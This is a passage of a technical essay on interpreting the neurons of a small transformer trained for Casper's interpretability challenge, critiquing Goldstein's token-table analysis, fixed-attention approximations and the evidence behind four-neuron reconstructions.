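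The problem is that adding a constant to every entry of f and subtracting it from every entry of g leaves all the sums unchanged. Adding 4 to f and subtracting 4 from g in the example gives

f = (6, 3, 5, 1)

g = (−6, −5, −3, −2)

These tables produce the same grid as before, with c still at −0.5, but now every first token has a positive entry and every second token has a negative one. Even token 3 has a positive entry, though the neuron never fires in its row. Moving a constant between either table and c also leaves the grid unchanged.

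Goldstein's formula produces one particular pair of tables, but their values depend on an arbitrary split between token embeddings and position vectors. Adding the same vector v to all 114 token embeddings and subtracting it from all three position vectors leaves the vectors entering the attention layer unchanged, so the network gives the same output on every input, even with its real attention. But the formula uses the embeddings without the position vectors, so every entry of f shifts by one constant and every entry of g by another. Unless both shifts happen to be zero, c changes to compensate. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have tables with different signs.

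This affects Goldstein's remark, when he introduces the tables, that they are "privileged", meaning that a positive entry makes the sum more likely to pass through the ReLU and a negative entry makes it likely that the ReLU will set the sum to zero. He is right that larger entries favor firing, because each neuron has a fixed threshold and a larger entry from its table always moves the sum closer to that threshold or further past it.

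The remark about zero, though, holds only as a comparison between tokens. If one first token has a positive entry and a second has a negative one, the first has the larger entry, so by the nesting argument it fires at every y where the second does, and possibly at more. In the example's original tables, the tokens with positive entries fire three times and twice, and those with negative entries fire once and not at all. But shifting the table changes which tokens fall on each side of zero, and if the shift makes every entry positive, as above, there are no negative entries to compare them with.

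One way to fix the zero point is to subtract each table's average from its entries and add it to c. The average of f in the example is −0.25 and the average of g is 0, so the centered version is

f = (2.25, −0.75, 1.25, −2.75)

g = (−2, −1, 1, 2)

c = −0.75

A positive entry now means that the token gives a higher pre-activation than the average first token would at the same y. The constant is the average pre-activation over all sixteen pairs. Shifts in the original tables don't affect any of these numbers. A positive entry doesn't guarantee that the neuron fires on any particular pair.

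Determining whether the neuron fires across a whole row requires g as well as f. The neuron never fires in row x if c + f(x) plus the largest entry of g is zero or below, and it always fires there if c + f(x) plus the smallest entry of g is above zero. In the original tables, the neuron never fires for a first token whose entry is −1.5 or lower, and always fires for one whose entry is above 2.5. Only token 3 meets either condition. For the other three tokens, whose entries are 2, −1 and 1, firing depends on y, which the signs of the entries don't show. On a plot of f, horizontal lines at −1.5 and 2.5 would be more informative than a line at zero.

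### What the firing does to the label

Token tables show when a neuron fires, but not whether firing makes label 1 more or less likely. That depends on the neuron's read-out weight, which the tables leave out.

Let v be the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation, and let u₁ and u₀ be the unembedding's vectors for the answers 1 and 0. The read-out weight is then

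ρ = v · (u₁ − u₀)

Goldstein calculates the read-out weights for all 1,024 neurons at once by multiplying the MLP's output weights by the difference between the two unembedding columns. Unlike the token tables, these weights don't depend on attention, so averaging the attention introduces no error into them.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by its read-out weight gives its vote on a pair:

vote = ρ · ReLU(c + f(x) + g(y))

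If the neuron in the example has a read-out weight of 2, its votes along row 0 are 0, 1, 5 and 7, where 0 is neutral and the positive votes are towards label 1. If its read-out weight is −2, the votes are 0, −1, −5 and −7. The tables and the firing region are the same in both cases. In Goldstein's plots of real neurons, positive votes are red, negative votes are blue, and pairs where the neuron doesn't fire are gray.

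The network's full score for 1 relative to 0 is the sum of all 1,024 votes plus two other terms. One comes from the MLP's output bias and is the same for every pair. The other comes from the pre-MLP residual stream, which also reaches the unembedding directly. With attention fixed, this second term is a constant plus a number for x plus a number for y. When Goldstein adds up the votes of selected neurons, he sets both extra terms to zero. He acknowledges that this makes the comparison with the full network imperfect.

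The sizes of the table entries are also hard to interpret without the read-out weight. Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output vector doubles its pre-activations and halves its read-out weight, but leaves all of its votes the same. A neuron with large table entries therefore doesn't necessarily matter more than one with small entries. To compare neurons, one first has to multiply each neuron's tables by the size of its read-out weight.

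Goldstein uses row 30, where the label switches from 0 to 1 at y = 20.5, to illustrate how votes combine. One neuron computes roughly y − 20.5 and fires from y = 21, voting for label 1. Another computes roughly 20.5 − y and fires up to y = 20, voting for label 0. With read-out weights of 1 and −1, the two votes always add to y − 20.5.

The direct path from the residual stream could produce a straight line like this without a ReLU. The ReLU is useful when different rows need different treatment, because a low entry in the table for x can keep a neuron from firing anywhere in a row. In row 105, where the labels run from 1 to 0, both of these neurons would push the wrong way near the ends of the row. If each neuron's table has a low enough entry for 105, neither fires in that row, and other neurons can determine the label.

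The votes also vary widely in strength along row 30. They add up to 0.5 at y = 21 and to 91.5 at y = 112, so an opposing vote of 1 from another neuron would change the label at y = 21 but not at y = 112.

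## Four neurons read this way in summer 2023

Token tables are only useful if people can make sense of them for real neurons. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Goldstein argues that they can for four of the network's 1,024 neurons. He interprets these tables in light of a guess that neurons throughout the network each contribute to the labels over large stretches of a row, and that the sum of these contributions determines the labels.

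### Painting a row with votes

Goldstein describes the neurons as painting parts of a row, and proposes four basic operations:

- all-1: vote for label 1 across the whole row
- right-1: vote for label 1 from some column to the right edge
- left-0: vote for label 0 from the left edge to some column
- right-0: vote for label 0 from some column to the right edge

Sums of these can produce all six row patterns in Casper's rule. A "2" means that the vote counts double.

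| Labels from left to right | Votes that produce them |
|---|---|
| all 1 | all-1 |
| all 0 | left-0 + right-0 |
| 1, then 0 | all-1 + 2 × right-0 |
| 0, then 1 | left-0 + right-1, or all-1 + 2 × left-0 |
| 0, then 1, then 0 | all-1 + 2 × left-0 + 2 × right-0 |
| 1, then 0, then 1 | all-1 + 2 × right-0 + 2 × right-1, with right-1 starting farther right |

Row 36 has label 0 up to y = 41, label 1 from y = 42 to 59, and label 0 from y = 60. The all-1 vote adds 1 in every column. The double left-0 vote subtracts 2 up to y = 41, and the double right-0 vote subtracts 2 from y = 60. The totals are −1, then 1, then −1, which give the correct labels.

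Real neurons contribute less evenly. If a neuron's table for y rises or falls steadily, its contribution grows with distance from its cutoff. This changes where the cutoff has to be, and the neuron can fire past the boundary it helps to place without causing errors. Suppose the all-1 neuron contributes 5 in every column of row 36, the left-0 neuron contributes −ReLU(46.5 − y), and the right-0 neuron contributes −ReLU(y − 54.5). The total is −0.5 at y = 41 and 0.5 at y = 42, then 0.5 at y = 59 and −0.5 at y = 60. A positive total gives label 1 and a negative total gives label 0, so every label in the row is correct. The left-0 neuron fires up to y = 46 and the right-0 neuron starts at y = 55, so each contributes toward 0 on five columns where the label is 1, but the all-1 neuron's contribution is larger there.

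### Sorting the rows before reading an x table

Plotted in order from 0 to 112, the table for x of a real neuron looks like noise, partly because neighbouring rows can have unrelated patterns. These are the correct labels for twelve rows near the bottom of the grid:

| Rows | Labels | Switches at |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 98 | 1, then 0 | 35.5, 34.5 |
| 99, 100 | all 0 | none |
| 101 | all 1 | none |
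| 102, 103 | 0, then 1 | 77.5, 78.5 |
| 104 | all 0 | none |
| 105 to 108 | 1, then 0 | 27.5, 26.5, 25.5, 24.5 |

A right-0 neuron should fire on the right of rows 97 and 98, stay off in rows 101 to 103, and fire again from row 105. Its table for x has to jump down and back up within a few entries, even if the neuron's job is simple.

Goldstein deals with this by sorting the rows. He marks each row as all 0, all 1, or switching in a particular direction at one or more of the three boundaries. A "mask" then highlights the table entries for rows with the same marks. His mask 9, for example, selects the rows that switch only at the diagonal x + y = 133, from 1 on the left to 0 on the right. Eleven rows qualify: 72, 77, 80, 87, 92, 97, 98, 105, 106, 107 and 108. Their cutoffs move left by one column each time x increases by 1, so a trend in the neuron's entries should be visible without the other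 102 rows.

The sorting relies on knowing Casper's rule, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not have. They could have sorted rows by the network's own labels, which only requires running it on every pair, but they would have had to work out which switches belong to the same boundary.

### Neurons 877, 397, 632 and 78

Neuron 877 is the right-0 neuron. Its read-out weight is negative, and on the grid its votes form horizontal stripes that start at the right edge. In the lower rows, the stripes end near the diagonal, usually a few columns too far left. In some rows near the top with labels 0, 1, 0, they run slightly past the curve y² = 600√x. Both overshoots are in the direction we would expect from the row 36 example.

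In 877's table for x, the mask 9 entries are all positive, rise roughly with x, and include some of the highest in the table. The rows that switch from 0 to 1 at y² = 600√x, such as 102 and 103, all have negative entries. The signs depend on an arbitrary shift, but the order of the entries doesn't, so 105 pushes the neuron towards firing more than 102 does at every y. The table for y rises roughly from left to right. Because both tables rise, the neuron fires to the right of a cutoff that moves left as x grows, as the diagonal does.

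Neuron 397 votes for 0 on the left. In the lower rows its stripes run from the left edge to the curve y² = 600√x, and mostly past it. In some upper rows they also continue to that curve, although the label should already have changed at x² = 200√y. In row 30 the label changes near y = 20 and the curve y² = 600√x is near y = 57, so a neuron that fired all the way to y = 57 would vote for 0 on 37 columns labeled 1.

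Neuron 397's table for x is roughly the reverse of neuron 877's, with negative entries in the mask 9 rows and positive entries in the mask 6 rows. Mask 6 appears from context to contain the rows that switch from 0 to 1 at y² = 600√x. The entries in the table for y roughly decrease, as expected for a neuron that fires on the left.

Neuron 632 largely cancels the errors that 397 would cause in the upper rows. It fires to the right of x² = 200√y, where it pushes the output toward 1, and its boundary mostly matches the shape of that curve. The values in its table for y roughly rise. Goldstein finds the pattern in its table for x weaker than in the others, but he sees a rough decline among the highlighted rows between 20 and 40. Under the rule, the decline should appear there and not earlier, because below row 20 the curve stays within the first four columns and the cutoff hardly moves. From row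 23 to row 40, the first column labeled 1 moves from y = 7 to y = 65, so f has to fall.

Neuron 78 pushes the output toward 1 across whole rows, though its strongest push is weaker than that of the other three neurons. It acts on every row that should be all 1, and in the upper rows it and neuron 632 together outweigh neuron 397's push toward 0. The entries in its table for x are positive for all-1 rows and negative for all-0 rows. The entries for y are small and show no clear trend, which fits a neuron whose output hardly depends on y.

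The activation maps, which come from the real network, already show that neuron 877 fires in rows 105 to 108 and not on the right side of row 102. If fixed attention is a fair approximation, the tables will almost certainly have a higher entry for 105 than for 102, so that difference adds little. The tables are more useful for separating the effects of the x and y tokens, which the maps show only in combination. The x token largely determines whether 877 can fire in a row, and the y token determines where in the row it starts firing.

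### Do the tables add up to the boundaries?

Goldstein also tests whether the tables for x and y fit each other. Since f(x) + g(y) is close to −c along the edge of a firing region, plotting f(x) + g(133 − x) against x should give a flat line if 877's cutoff follows the diagonal. For the mask 9 rows, his plot of this sum is flatter than f alone, and replacing 133 with 134 makes it look flatter still. He wonders whether he has an off-by-one error or is "cheating/overfitting".

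This can happen without an off-by-one error. If both tables are straight lines with the same slope, f(x) = ax and g(y) = ay, then f(x) + g(s − x) = as, which doesn't depend on x, so the plot would be flat whether s is 133, 134 or 100. Flatness shows that the neuron's edge is parallel to the diagonal, but not where the edge is. If the tables are only roughly straight, small irregularities in g can easily make one diagonal look better than the next, especially with only eleven points.

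The height of the line would locate the edge, because it should equal −c, but Goldstein did not compare the height with −c. He assumed that the constant third token contributes little and noted that the bias moves the line away from zero. Even a correct height would be hard to interpret, because a neuron that overshoots has a positive pre-activation at the label boundary. In the row 36 example, the right-0 neuron's pre-activation is already 4.5 at y = 59, the last column labeled 1.

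Being flatter than f alone is also an easy test to pass. If f rises by 1 per row and g by k per column, the sum along the diagonal changes by 1 − k per row, which is less steep than f for any k between 0 and 2. The neuron's cutoff moves left by 1/k columns per row, so any neuron whose cutoff moves left by more than half a column per row passes. A neuron whose cutoff moves left by three columns per row would pass, although its edge would look nothing like the diagonal. A much stricter test would be to compute the cutoff in each row from f, g and c and compare it with 133 − x.

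For neuron 632 the curve is x² = 200√y, or y = x⁴ / 40,000. Goldstein rounds y up to a whole column and adds g at that column to f(x). The sum is again flatter than f, and he concludes that the two tables "very roughly" approximate the curve. The group is a little larger here, with thirteen rows between 20 and 40 that switch from 0 to 1 at the curve, twelve of them consecutive (23 to 34). The curve also bends, so the sum is flat only if the tables match its changing slope. That makes a good result harder to get by chance than for the diagonal, but Goldstein judged the flatness by eye and gives no number.

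Neuron 397 gave no clear result. The entries in its table for y fall, so f should rise along the mask 6 rows if the neuron follows y² = 600√x. Goldstein couldn't tell whether the entries in those rows rise, fall or stay level, and thought they might fall slightly. He points out that the network hasn't learned this stretch of the curve well, and its output there is closer to a vertical line.

The trend would have been hard to see anyway. Between rows 47 and 112, the curve moves from y = 64 to y = 79, less than a quarter of a column per row, while the diagonal moves a full column per row. If 397's table is about as irregular as 877's, the irregularities could easily hide a trend four times weaker than the diagonal's.

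Goldstein suspected that more training would smooth the tables until they rose or fell steadily and fitted together "like puzzle pieces". He suggested testing this by training the same network for longer or on all the pairs, but had not tried either.

### Replacing the layer with four neurons

The votes of these four neurons alone reproduce the full network's label on 98.7% of pairs, leaving about 166 mismatches in the whole grid. To test this, Goldstein sets the other 1,020 neurons, the MLP's output bias and the direct path from the residual stream to zero, then labels a pair 1 if the four votes add up to more than zero. He fits no new weights, because each neuron's vote uses its own read-out weight.

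The comparison is with the network, which disagrees with Casper's rule on 1.4% of pairs. The four neurons could match the rule on 97.3% to 99.9% of pairs, depending on how far their disagreements with the network overlap with the network's disagreements with the rule.

The four neurons do worst on rows that switch twice, which Goldstein calls "quite a mess". He makes an exception for rows 36 and 50, both labeled 0, 1, 0. In both rows, neuron 78 pushes toward 1 throughout, and neurons 877 and 397 outweigh it at the two ends, as the painting account predicts, although the cutoffs are slightly wrong.

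By the rule, 20 of the 113 rows switch twice. Even if all 166 mismatches fell in those rows, about eight per row, the four neurons would still match the network on nearly 93% of the pairs there. So the mess is probably more in how the votes look than in the labels they give, or it reflects the network's own mistakes in these rows.

The 98.7% figure uses the neurons' real activations, computed with attention that varies from pair to pair, so it doesn't test the token tables. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that with fixed attention, even the full set of 1,024 neurons matches the original network on only 92.9% of pairs. The 98.7% figure supports the painting account of what neurons do after the ReLU, but it doesn't show how well two tables and a constant predict when they fire.

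### Five families of neurons

Goldstein took every neuron whose largest vote exceeded 0.5 in size and sorted them by eye into five groups. Four of the groups each contain many neurons with maps similar to that of neuron 877, 397, 632 or 78. He does not claim that these four neurons are special.

The fifth group is small and votes for 1 on the left. Goldstein guessed that these neurons help with rows that switch twice, but they puzzled him because in many places they vote for 1 where the label is 0. Apart from the sign of their votes, they look much like the left-0 neurons. He wondered whether the two groups had appeared at the same time in training and whether more training would separate them.

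A row labeled 1, 0, 1 shows how such a neuron could be useful. Row 19 has label 1 up to y = 3 and again from y = 52. This score gives the right label in every column:

score = 1 − ReLU(52.5 − y) + 3 × ReLU(19.5 − y)

The left-0 term alone would make the label 0 up to y = 51. As y decreases, the left-1 term starts to counteract it at y = 19 and outweighs it at y = 3. From y = 4 to y = 19, the left-1 neuron pushes the label toward 1 although the label is 0, and it fires only where the left-0 neuron also fires. Both features match what puzzled Goldstein, but the example doesn't show that the trained network works this way.

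### How much weight the match can bear

Casper's challenge fixed the network, but Goldstein could still choose which neurons to use, and there are more than 45 billion ways to choose four from 1,024. He says that he chose his deliberately, but he doesn't say how many other sets he tried or how well they did. A set with one neuron from each of the four large families might do about as well, in which case the 98.7% figure would be evidence about the families but little evidence about these particular neurons.

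Finding a small part of a network that reproduces its behavior is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since there may be many such parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then tested every possible sub-network on its own. They found 85 that reproduced the behavior perfectly. On average, the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways. Casper's network is far larger and Goldstein's match is imperfect, so there is even less reason to assume that the four neurons are the only set that works.

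The match also doesn't show that the four neurons supply most of the network's score. If the votes of the other 1,020 neurons added up to ten times the votes of these four on every pair, deleting those 1,020 would change no labels. The natural check is to delete only neurons 877, 397, 632 and 78 and see whether the network still works, but Goldstein doesn't report trying this. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied small language models, selecting groups of 12 neurons that could change a model's answer to a question and testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale, but backups of this kind seem likely in a network with large families of similar neurons.

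Setting neurons to zero causes another problem because it removes their average activity as well as whatever varies between inputs. In another of Yavuz's experiments, zeroing 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Giving the same neurons their values from other questions had almost no effect, since those values were nearly the same for every question. Here, each of the 1,020 other neurons could similarly take its activation from a randomly chosen pair, which would preserve its average contribution while removing its information about x and y. Leaving the direct path and the output bias in place would make the comparison with the full network fairer.

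Running the same search where there is nothing to find would show how much of the 98.7% comes from choosing the best among so many neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running an interpretability method on many randomized versions of a network and counting how often it produces an explanation that fits at least as well as the explanation of the original network. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of randomized networks plus one, so with 99 randomized networks it can be no lower than 1 in 100. Applying this test to Goldstein's result would mean searching each randomized network for its own best four neurons, a comparison he does not report.

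A similar test of the masks would take much less work. If no more than half of 877's x entries are positive, eleven rows picked at random would all have positive entries less than once in 2,000 draws, so the mask 9 entries are unlikely to all be positive by luck. Their upward trend is less certain. Drawing many random sets of eleven rows and counting how often their entries rise as steadily would show how likely such a trend is by chance.

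## What fixed attention leaves out

The token tables for neurons 877, 397, 632 and 78 assume fixed attention. In the real network, attention changes with every pair, and holding it at its average preserves only 92.9% of the labels. Comparing the tables with the exact pair grid, which comes from the real network, shows what the tables leave out. The network is small enough that one can also derive the source of the difference.

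### The exact pre-activation

A head sets its attention weights by scoring each of the three positions. Each score depends on the vector at the position being scored and the vector at the last position. Before attention, the vector at the last position is the same for every pair, so the first position's score, s(x), depends only on x, the second's, t(y), depends only on y, and the last's, u, is constant.

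The head then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

weight on x = exp(s(x)) / D(x, y)

weight on y = exp(t(y)) / D(x, y)

weight on the last token = exp(u) / D(x, y)

where D(x, y) = exp(s(x)) + exp(t(y)) + exp(u)

The two tokens interact only through the denominator D. A first token with a high score increases D, which leaves less attention for y.

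For a given neuron, let v_A(x) be the amount the head would add to the pre-activation if all of its attention went to the first position, and define v_B(y) and v_C in the same way for the other two. The head's actual contribution is

[exp(s(x)) v_A(x) + exp(t(y)) v_B(y) + exp(u) v_C] / [exp(s(x)) + exp(t(y)) + exp(u)]

The numerator and denominator are each a term for x plus a term for y plus a constant, but their ratio usually can't be written that way. The neuron's exact pre-activation is the sum of eight such ratios, one per head, plus a constant k that accounts for the neuron's bias and the vector already at the last position.

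A made-up network with one head and four possible pairs shows the effect. Let exp(s(0)) = 2 and exp(s(1)) = 8, with the other two exponentials always 1. D is then 4 in row 0 and 10 in row 1, so y gets a weight of 0.25 in row 0 and 0.1 in row 1. Let v_A(0) = −8, v_A(1) = −5, v_B(0) = 0 and v_B(1) = 20, with v_C and k both zero. Averaged over the four pairs, the weights are 0.65 on x and 0.175 on y.

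| Pair | Pre-activation with real attention | With fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −4 | −5.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1.7 |
| (1, 0) | −4 | −3.25 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 0.25 |

Going from y = 0 to y = 1 raises the real pre-activation by 5 in row 0 and by 2 in row 1. With fixed attention, it rises by 3.5 in both rows. The real neuron fires only on (0, 1), while the tables predict that it fires only on (1, 1).

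Even so, the firing regions in a single-head network must follow the nesting rule. Multiplying the pre-activation by D gives an additive result and doesn't change the sign, because D is always positive. Some pair of tables therefore gives exactly the right firing region, although averaging the attention may not produce that pair.

This argument fails with two heads. We can add a second head to the example whose attention never varies and which contributes 3.5 for x = 0, 4.5 for x = 1, 0 for y = 0 and −3.5 for y = 1. The pre-activations become −0.5 and 1 in row 0, and 0.5 and −1 in row 1. The neuron now fires only on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is exclusive-or, a pattern no neuron can produce with fixed attention. Holding the first head at its average weights would instead make the neuron fire on both pairs in row 1 and neither pair in row 0.

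### Testing a grid for additivity

Write z(x, y) for an entry in a neuron's exact pair grid. If two tables and a constant give the whole grid, then for any two rows x and x′ and any two columns y and y′,

z(x, y) − z(x, y′) − z(x′, y) + z(x′, y′) = 0

because every term in c + f(x) + g(y) cancels. For the four real values in the table above, the sum is −4 − 1 + 4 − 2 = −3, so no tables can reproduce that grid exactly.

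The converse also holds, and checking it only requires setting x′ and y′ to 0 and trying every x and y. If the result is always zero, then c = z(0, 0), f(x) = z(x, 0) − z(0, 0) and g(y) = z(0, y) − z(0, 0) reproduce the grid. These may still differ from the tables that come from averaged attention.

A real neuron will almost certainly fail the test, so the useful question is by how much. Statisticians answer it for any two-way table by splitting each entry into four parts:

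z(x, y) = μ + row(x) + column(y) + interaction(x, y)

Here μ is the average of the whole grid, row(x) is the average of row x minus μ, column(y) is the average of column y minus μ, and the interaction is whatever remains. The first three parts sum to the additive grid closest to the real one, measured by total squared error. Dividing the interaction's sum of squares by the sum of squares of z − μ gives the share of the neuron's variation that no pair of tables can capture.

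In the one-head example that share is 13%. The best additive grid has −3.25 and 0.25 in row 0, and −4.75 and −1.25 in row 1, so it correctly predicts that the neuron fires only on (0, 1). Its squared errors add up to 2.25, which is the unavoidable part, compared with 14.4 for the fixed-attention tables. Most of the error in those tables therefore comes from averaging the attention weights and would disappear with better tables.

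For Casper's network, anyone with the exact pair grid could easily get better tables by averaging its rows and columns, without fixing attention. Squared error weights all pairs equally, though, even where the pre-activation is so far from zero that a large interaction doesn't matter, so it would also help to count the pairs for which the additive part has the wrong sign.

The split can also be made for each head. The pre-activation is a sum over heads, so a neuron's interaction is the sum of the heads' interactions, and one could identify which heads cause it. Neither Heimersheim and Hobbhahn nor Goldstein reports such a split for any neuron in the network.

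Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suggested studying the attention further by setting each attention weight to its average plus a fraction λ of its deviation from that average, then working out the effect of a small λ. They animated the two PCA directions as λ goes from 0 (fixed attention) to 1 (the real network). This is easier than they suggested because, as the derivation above shows, everything between the attention weights and the pre-activation is multiplication by constants and addition. Each pre-activation therefore changes linearly with λ, and small values of λ need no separate approximation. In the one-head example, the pre-activation for (0, 1) goes from −1.7 to 1 and crosses zero at λ = 0.63. Doing this for all 1,024 neurons would show which of them change sign on the pairs that fixed attention mislabels.

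### Two heads account for most of the loss

Goldstein measured how attention affects the final labels by fixing some heads and leaving others free. The percentages are the share of pairs to which the altered network gives the same label as the original, and the numbers of changed labels are derived from them.

| Heads with real attention | Agreement with the full network | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
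| none | 92.9% | about 910 |
| head 2 | 97.1% | about 370 |
| heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% | about 140 |

Freeing head 2 alone restores nearly 60% of the labels that fixed attention changes. Freeing head 4 as well brings that to about 85%. Keeping the other six heads at their averages changes roughly one label in ninety.

He also looked at how the heads score positions and tokens. Based on the position vectors alone, seven of the eight heads score x's position higher than y's. In heads 0, 1 and 5, the difference is more than 11. If these scores enter the exponential directly, x gets about 60,000 times as much attention as y before the tokens have any influence. If they are first divided by the square root of the head's size, as is usual, the factor is about 16 (assuming the eight heads share the 128 dimensions equally).

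A head that hardly ever attends to y contributes almost a pure function of x, so its interaction is close to zero, whatever weight it gives to the constant last token. This would explain why fixing heads like 0, 1 and 5 does so little harm. The scores of heads 2 and 4 rise somewhat with the token's number, while those of the other heads look more jagged. Head 2 also gives more attention to y than any other head does.

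Goldstein then asked how much information about x and y reaches the last position. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the 128-number vector after attention to predict which of the 113 values x or y had. The probe for x was right every time and the probe for y 78% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. The score for x was higher than he expected, but he couldn't find a mistake in his code.

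He concluded that the network passes x through completely and y only in part, and that it misplaces the switches within rows because its version of y is noisy. The probe results fit this account, but a score for exact matches is a poor measure of how noisy y is. If the probe mostly predicts 64 when y is 65, the vector still locates y to within one column. If its wrong predictions were scattered over the whole row, the network would make more errors near the boundaries than it does, and would also make errors far from them. The average size of the probe's errors would distinguish these cases.

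A probe also can't show what the later layers use. In an earlier experiment, Goldstein trained a linear probe to predict the network's label from the same vectors, and it was right on only 85.2% of pairs. This surprised him because the PCA picture had looked so clean. But this probe has only one straight boundary, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used two lines to reach 97.4%.

### Noise, or a signal about y?

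Heimersheim and Hobbhahn regard the variation in attention as noise that the network has memorized. They expected a network trained with constant attention to do almost as well. Casper accepted this view in his summary and wrote that the attention layers "did very little". Goldstein's working hypothesis is that heads 2 and 4, mostly head 2, bring a noisy value of y to the last position. When he fixed all the heads, breaks appeared within most rows of the label picture. Freeing these two heads smoothed out many of the breaks.

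The ablations don't settle this, because a head can carry y without varying its attention. If head 2 always gave y a weight of 0.6, it would deliver y's vector in full, and fixing the head at its average would change nothing. The drop in agreement shows that the MLP depends on head 2's variation, which is consistent with both accounts. On the noise account, the MLP has adapted to the vectors the heads produce, so removing the variation lowers agreement even if the variation carried nothing useful.

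The variation in attention could carry information about y, though. Suppose a head has the same value, v_B = 10, for every y, but its weight on y rises from 0.2 at the left edge of the grid to 0.6 at the right. Its contribution then rises from 2 to 6 along the row, and a neuron could use this to place a switch. With the weight fixed at its average of 0.4, the contribution would be 4 in every column, and the information about y would be lost. Goldstein's observation that the scores in heads 2 and 4 rise with the token's number makes this plausible, but nobody has shown that the network does it.

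One could test the idea by subtracting a neuron's fixed-attention grid from its exact grid and splitting the difference into row, column and interaction parts. A large column part that rises or falls steadily with y would mean that the neuron gets a rough measure of y's size from head 2's attention weights. If the difference is mostly interaction with no visible order, the noise account is more likely. One could also rerun the y probe with fixed attention, and its score should fall well below 78% if Goldstein's hypothesis is right.

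Casper's rule doesn't require attention to vary. Goldstein's hand-built transformer labels every pair correctly with two heads, one of which gives nearly all its attention to x and the other to y, whatever the pair. This supports Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's guess that a network with constant attention could solve the task, but it doesn't show whether training would find such a solution or what the trained network does with head 2.

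### Fixed denominators in GPT-2

Since x and y interact only through the denominator D, holding D constant makes every head additive. The numerators can still vary, so a token that gets more attention still contributes more. In the one-head example, setting D to 7, the average of 4 and 10, gives pre-activations of about −2.3 and 0.6 in row 0 and −5.7 and −2.9 in row 1. The neuron now fires on the correct pair, which it didn't with fixed attention. Holding D constant would also preserve a signal about y in the size of the attention weight. However, the weights no longer sum to 1.

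In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) applies this idea to GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Gibson reads the model's weights to look for first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of the preceding text, such as its topic or dialect.

For a fixed current token, Gibson approximates the attention that a first-layer head gives to position i as

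pos(i) × content(xᵢ) / D

where xᵢ is the token at that position and D is the sum of the same products over all positions so far. The factor pos(i) is the share of attention the position would get if every token were identical, and content(xᵢ) depends on the token. GPT-2 has LayerNorm, which mixes the two, so this separation is only approximate. It typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

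The important difference from Casper's network is the number of tokens. D is a weighted average of the content factors, and an average over many tokens varies less than its individual terms. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens drawn independently from one distribution, the standard deviation of D is about a seventh of that of a single content factor. Words in real text aren't independent, but Gibson finds that D is moderately stable within a text and fairly similar between texts for six of the twelve heads. These six heads have broad attention patterns that fade slowly with distance. In Casper's network, D has only three terms and one is constant, so averaging reduces the variation very little.

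Gibson takes the value of D for each of the six heads from a single "calibration text" with an ordinary share of stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). The six heads have similar position patterns, so one median pattern can replace them all. Their joint contribution to neuron j is then approximately

Σᵢ pos(i) × contribution(j, xᵢ)

For each neuron, contribution(j, ·) forms a token table with one entry for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Here, every token in the text uses the same table, and tokens farther back get less weight. In Casper's network, x and y each have their own table.

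Gibson selects a neuron if the 20th largest entry in its table, ignoring signs, exceeds a threshold set to select at least 100 neurons. Gibson reports finding hundreds. Neuron 704, for example, has high entries for "favour", "Labour" and "centre" and low ones for "favor", "color" and "center", so it should fire on Commonwealth English. It did not fire on the calibration text, so running the model on that text would not have revealed what Gibson found by reading the weights.

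It is harder to tell how many of the selected neurons have one clear subject. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the labels from each neuron's top 50 tokens. It was told to leave out neurons with offensive content or too many meaningless fragments, and to allow a few tokens that didn't fit, so the published list is selective and its labels are lenient.

The numerical check is more solid. At each position in a text, Gibson replaced the current token with "the", ran the model, and multiplied the six heads' real output by the neuron's input weights. Over 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between this number and the prediction was 0.9485, and the predictions missed a median of 14% of the variance. With a correlation that high, rescaling and shifting each neuron's predictions would reduce the missed variance to about 10%. The other 4% or so is probably systematic error, and Gibson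 reports a small, still unexplained bias in some neurons.

These figures cover only the part of the pre-activation that comes from the six heads, with "the" as the current token. Whether a neuron fires also depends on the actual current token, the other six heads and the bias. The approximation could match the context's contribution closely and still give the wrong sign for the total pre-activation.

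The fixed-attention approximation fails mainly on texts with an unusual share of stop words. Heads 0, 6 and 8 give stop words more or less weight than other words, so their denominators shift with how common stop words are. The Bible is one such text, and the method consistently underestimates the real contribution for a neuron that fires on religious writing. Computer code also has outlying denominators in heads 6 and 8. Gibson suggests using a program as the calibration text when studying code, or grouping texts by their denominators and giving each group its own constants.

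Fixing the denominator in Casper's network would cause similar errors. If a first token had an unusually high score, the fixed D would be too small for its entire row, so the errors would cover whole rows instead of being scattered over the grid.

Gibson's analysis stops at the first layer, where the vector at each position depends only on the token there and its position. In later layers, each vector also contains information from other tokens, so a table with one entry per token would have to average over everything that might precede it. The method also works only if the effects of position and content on a head's scores can be separated. They nearly can be in GPT-2, and Gibson considers the separation easier still in models that add a number for distance to the scores. But models with rotary position encodings rotate the vectors that determine the scores by an angle that depends on position.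 A head in such a model can score one token above another at one distance and below it at the next, in which case its attention can't be split into separate factors for position and content.

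## Two explanations of one network, and how they were tested

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation is that the network has memorized its training labels in compressed form and interpolates between them. Goldstein's explanation is that the network has learned which pattern each row follows and roughly where the row's labels switch, and its neurons label the row accordingly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also expected that knowing Casper's rule would not help them predict the network's behavior. This is nearly true for predicting the labels, because the challenge included a picture of the correct labels, which match the network's on 98.6% of pairs. The rule was more useful for reading neurons, since Goldstein's masks depend on it.

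### Casper's asterisk

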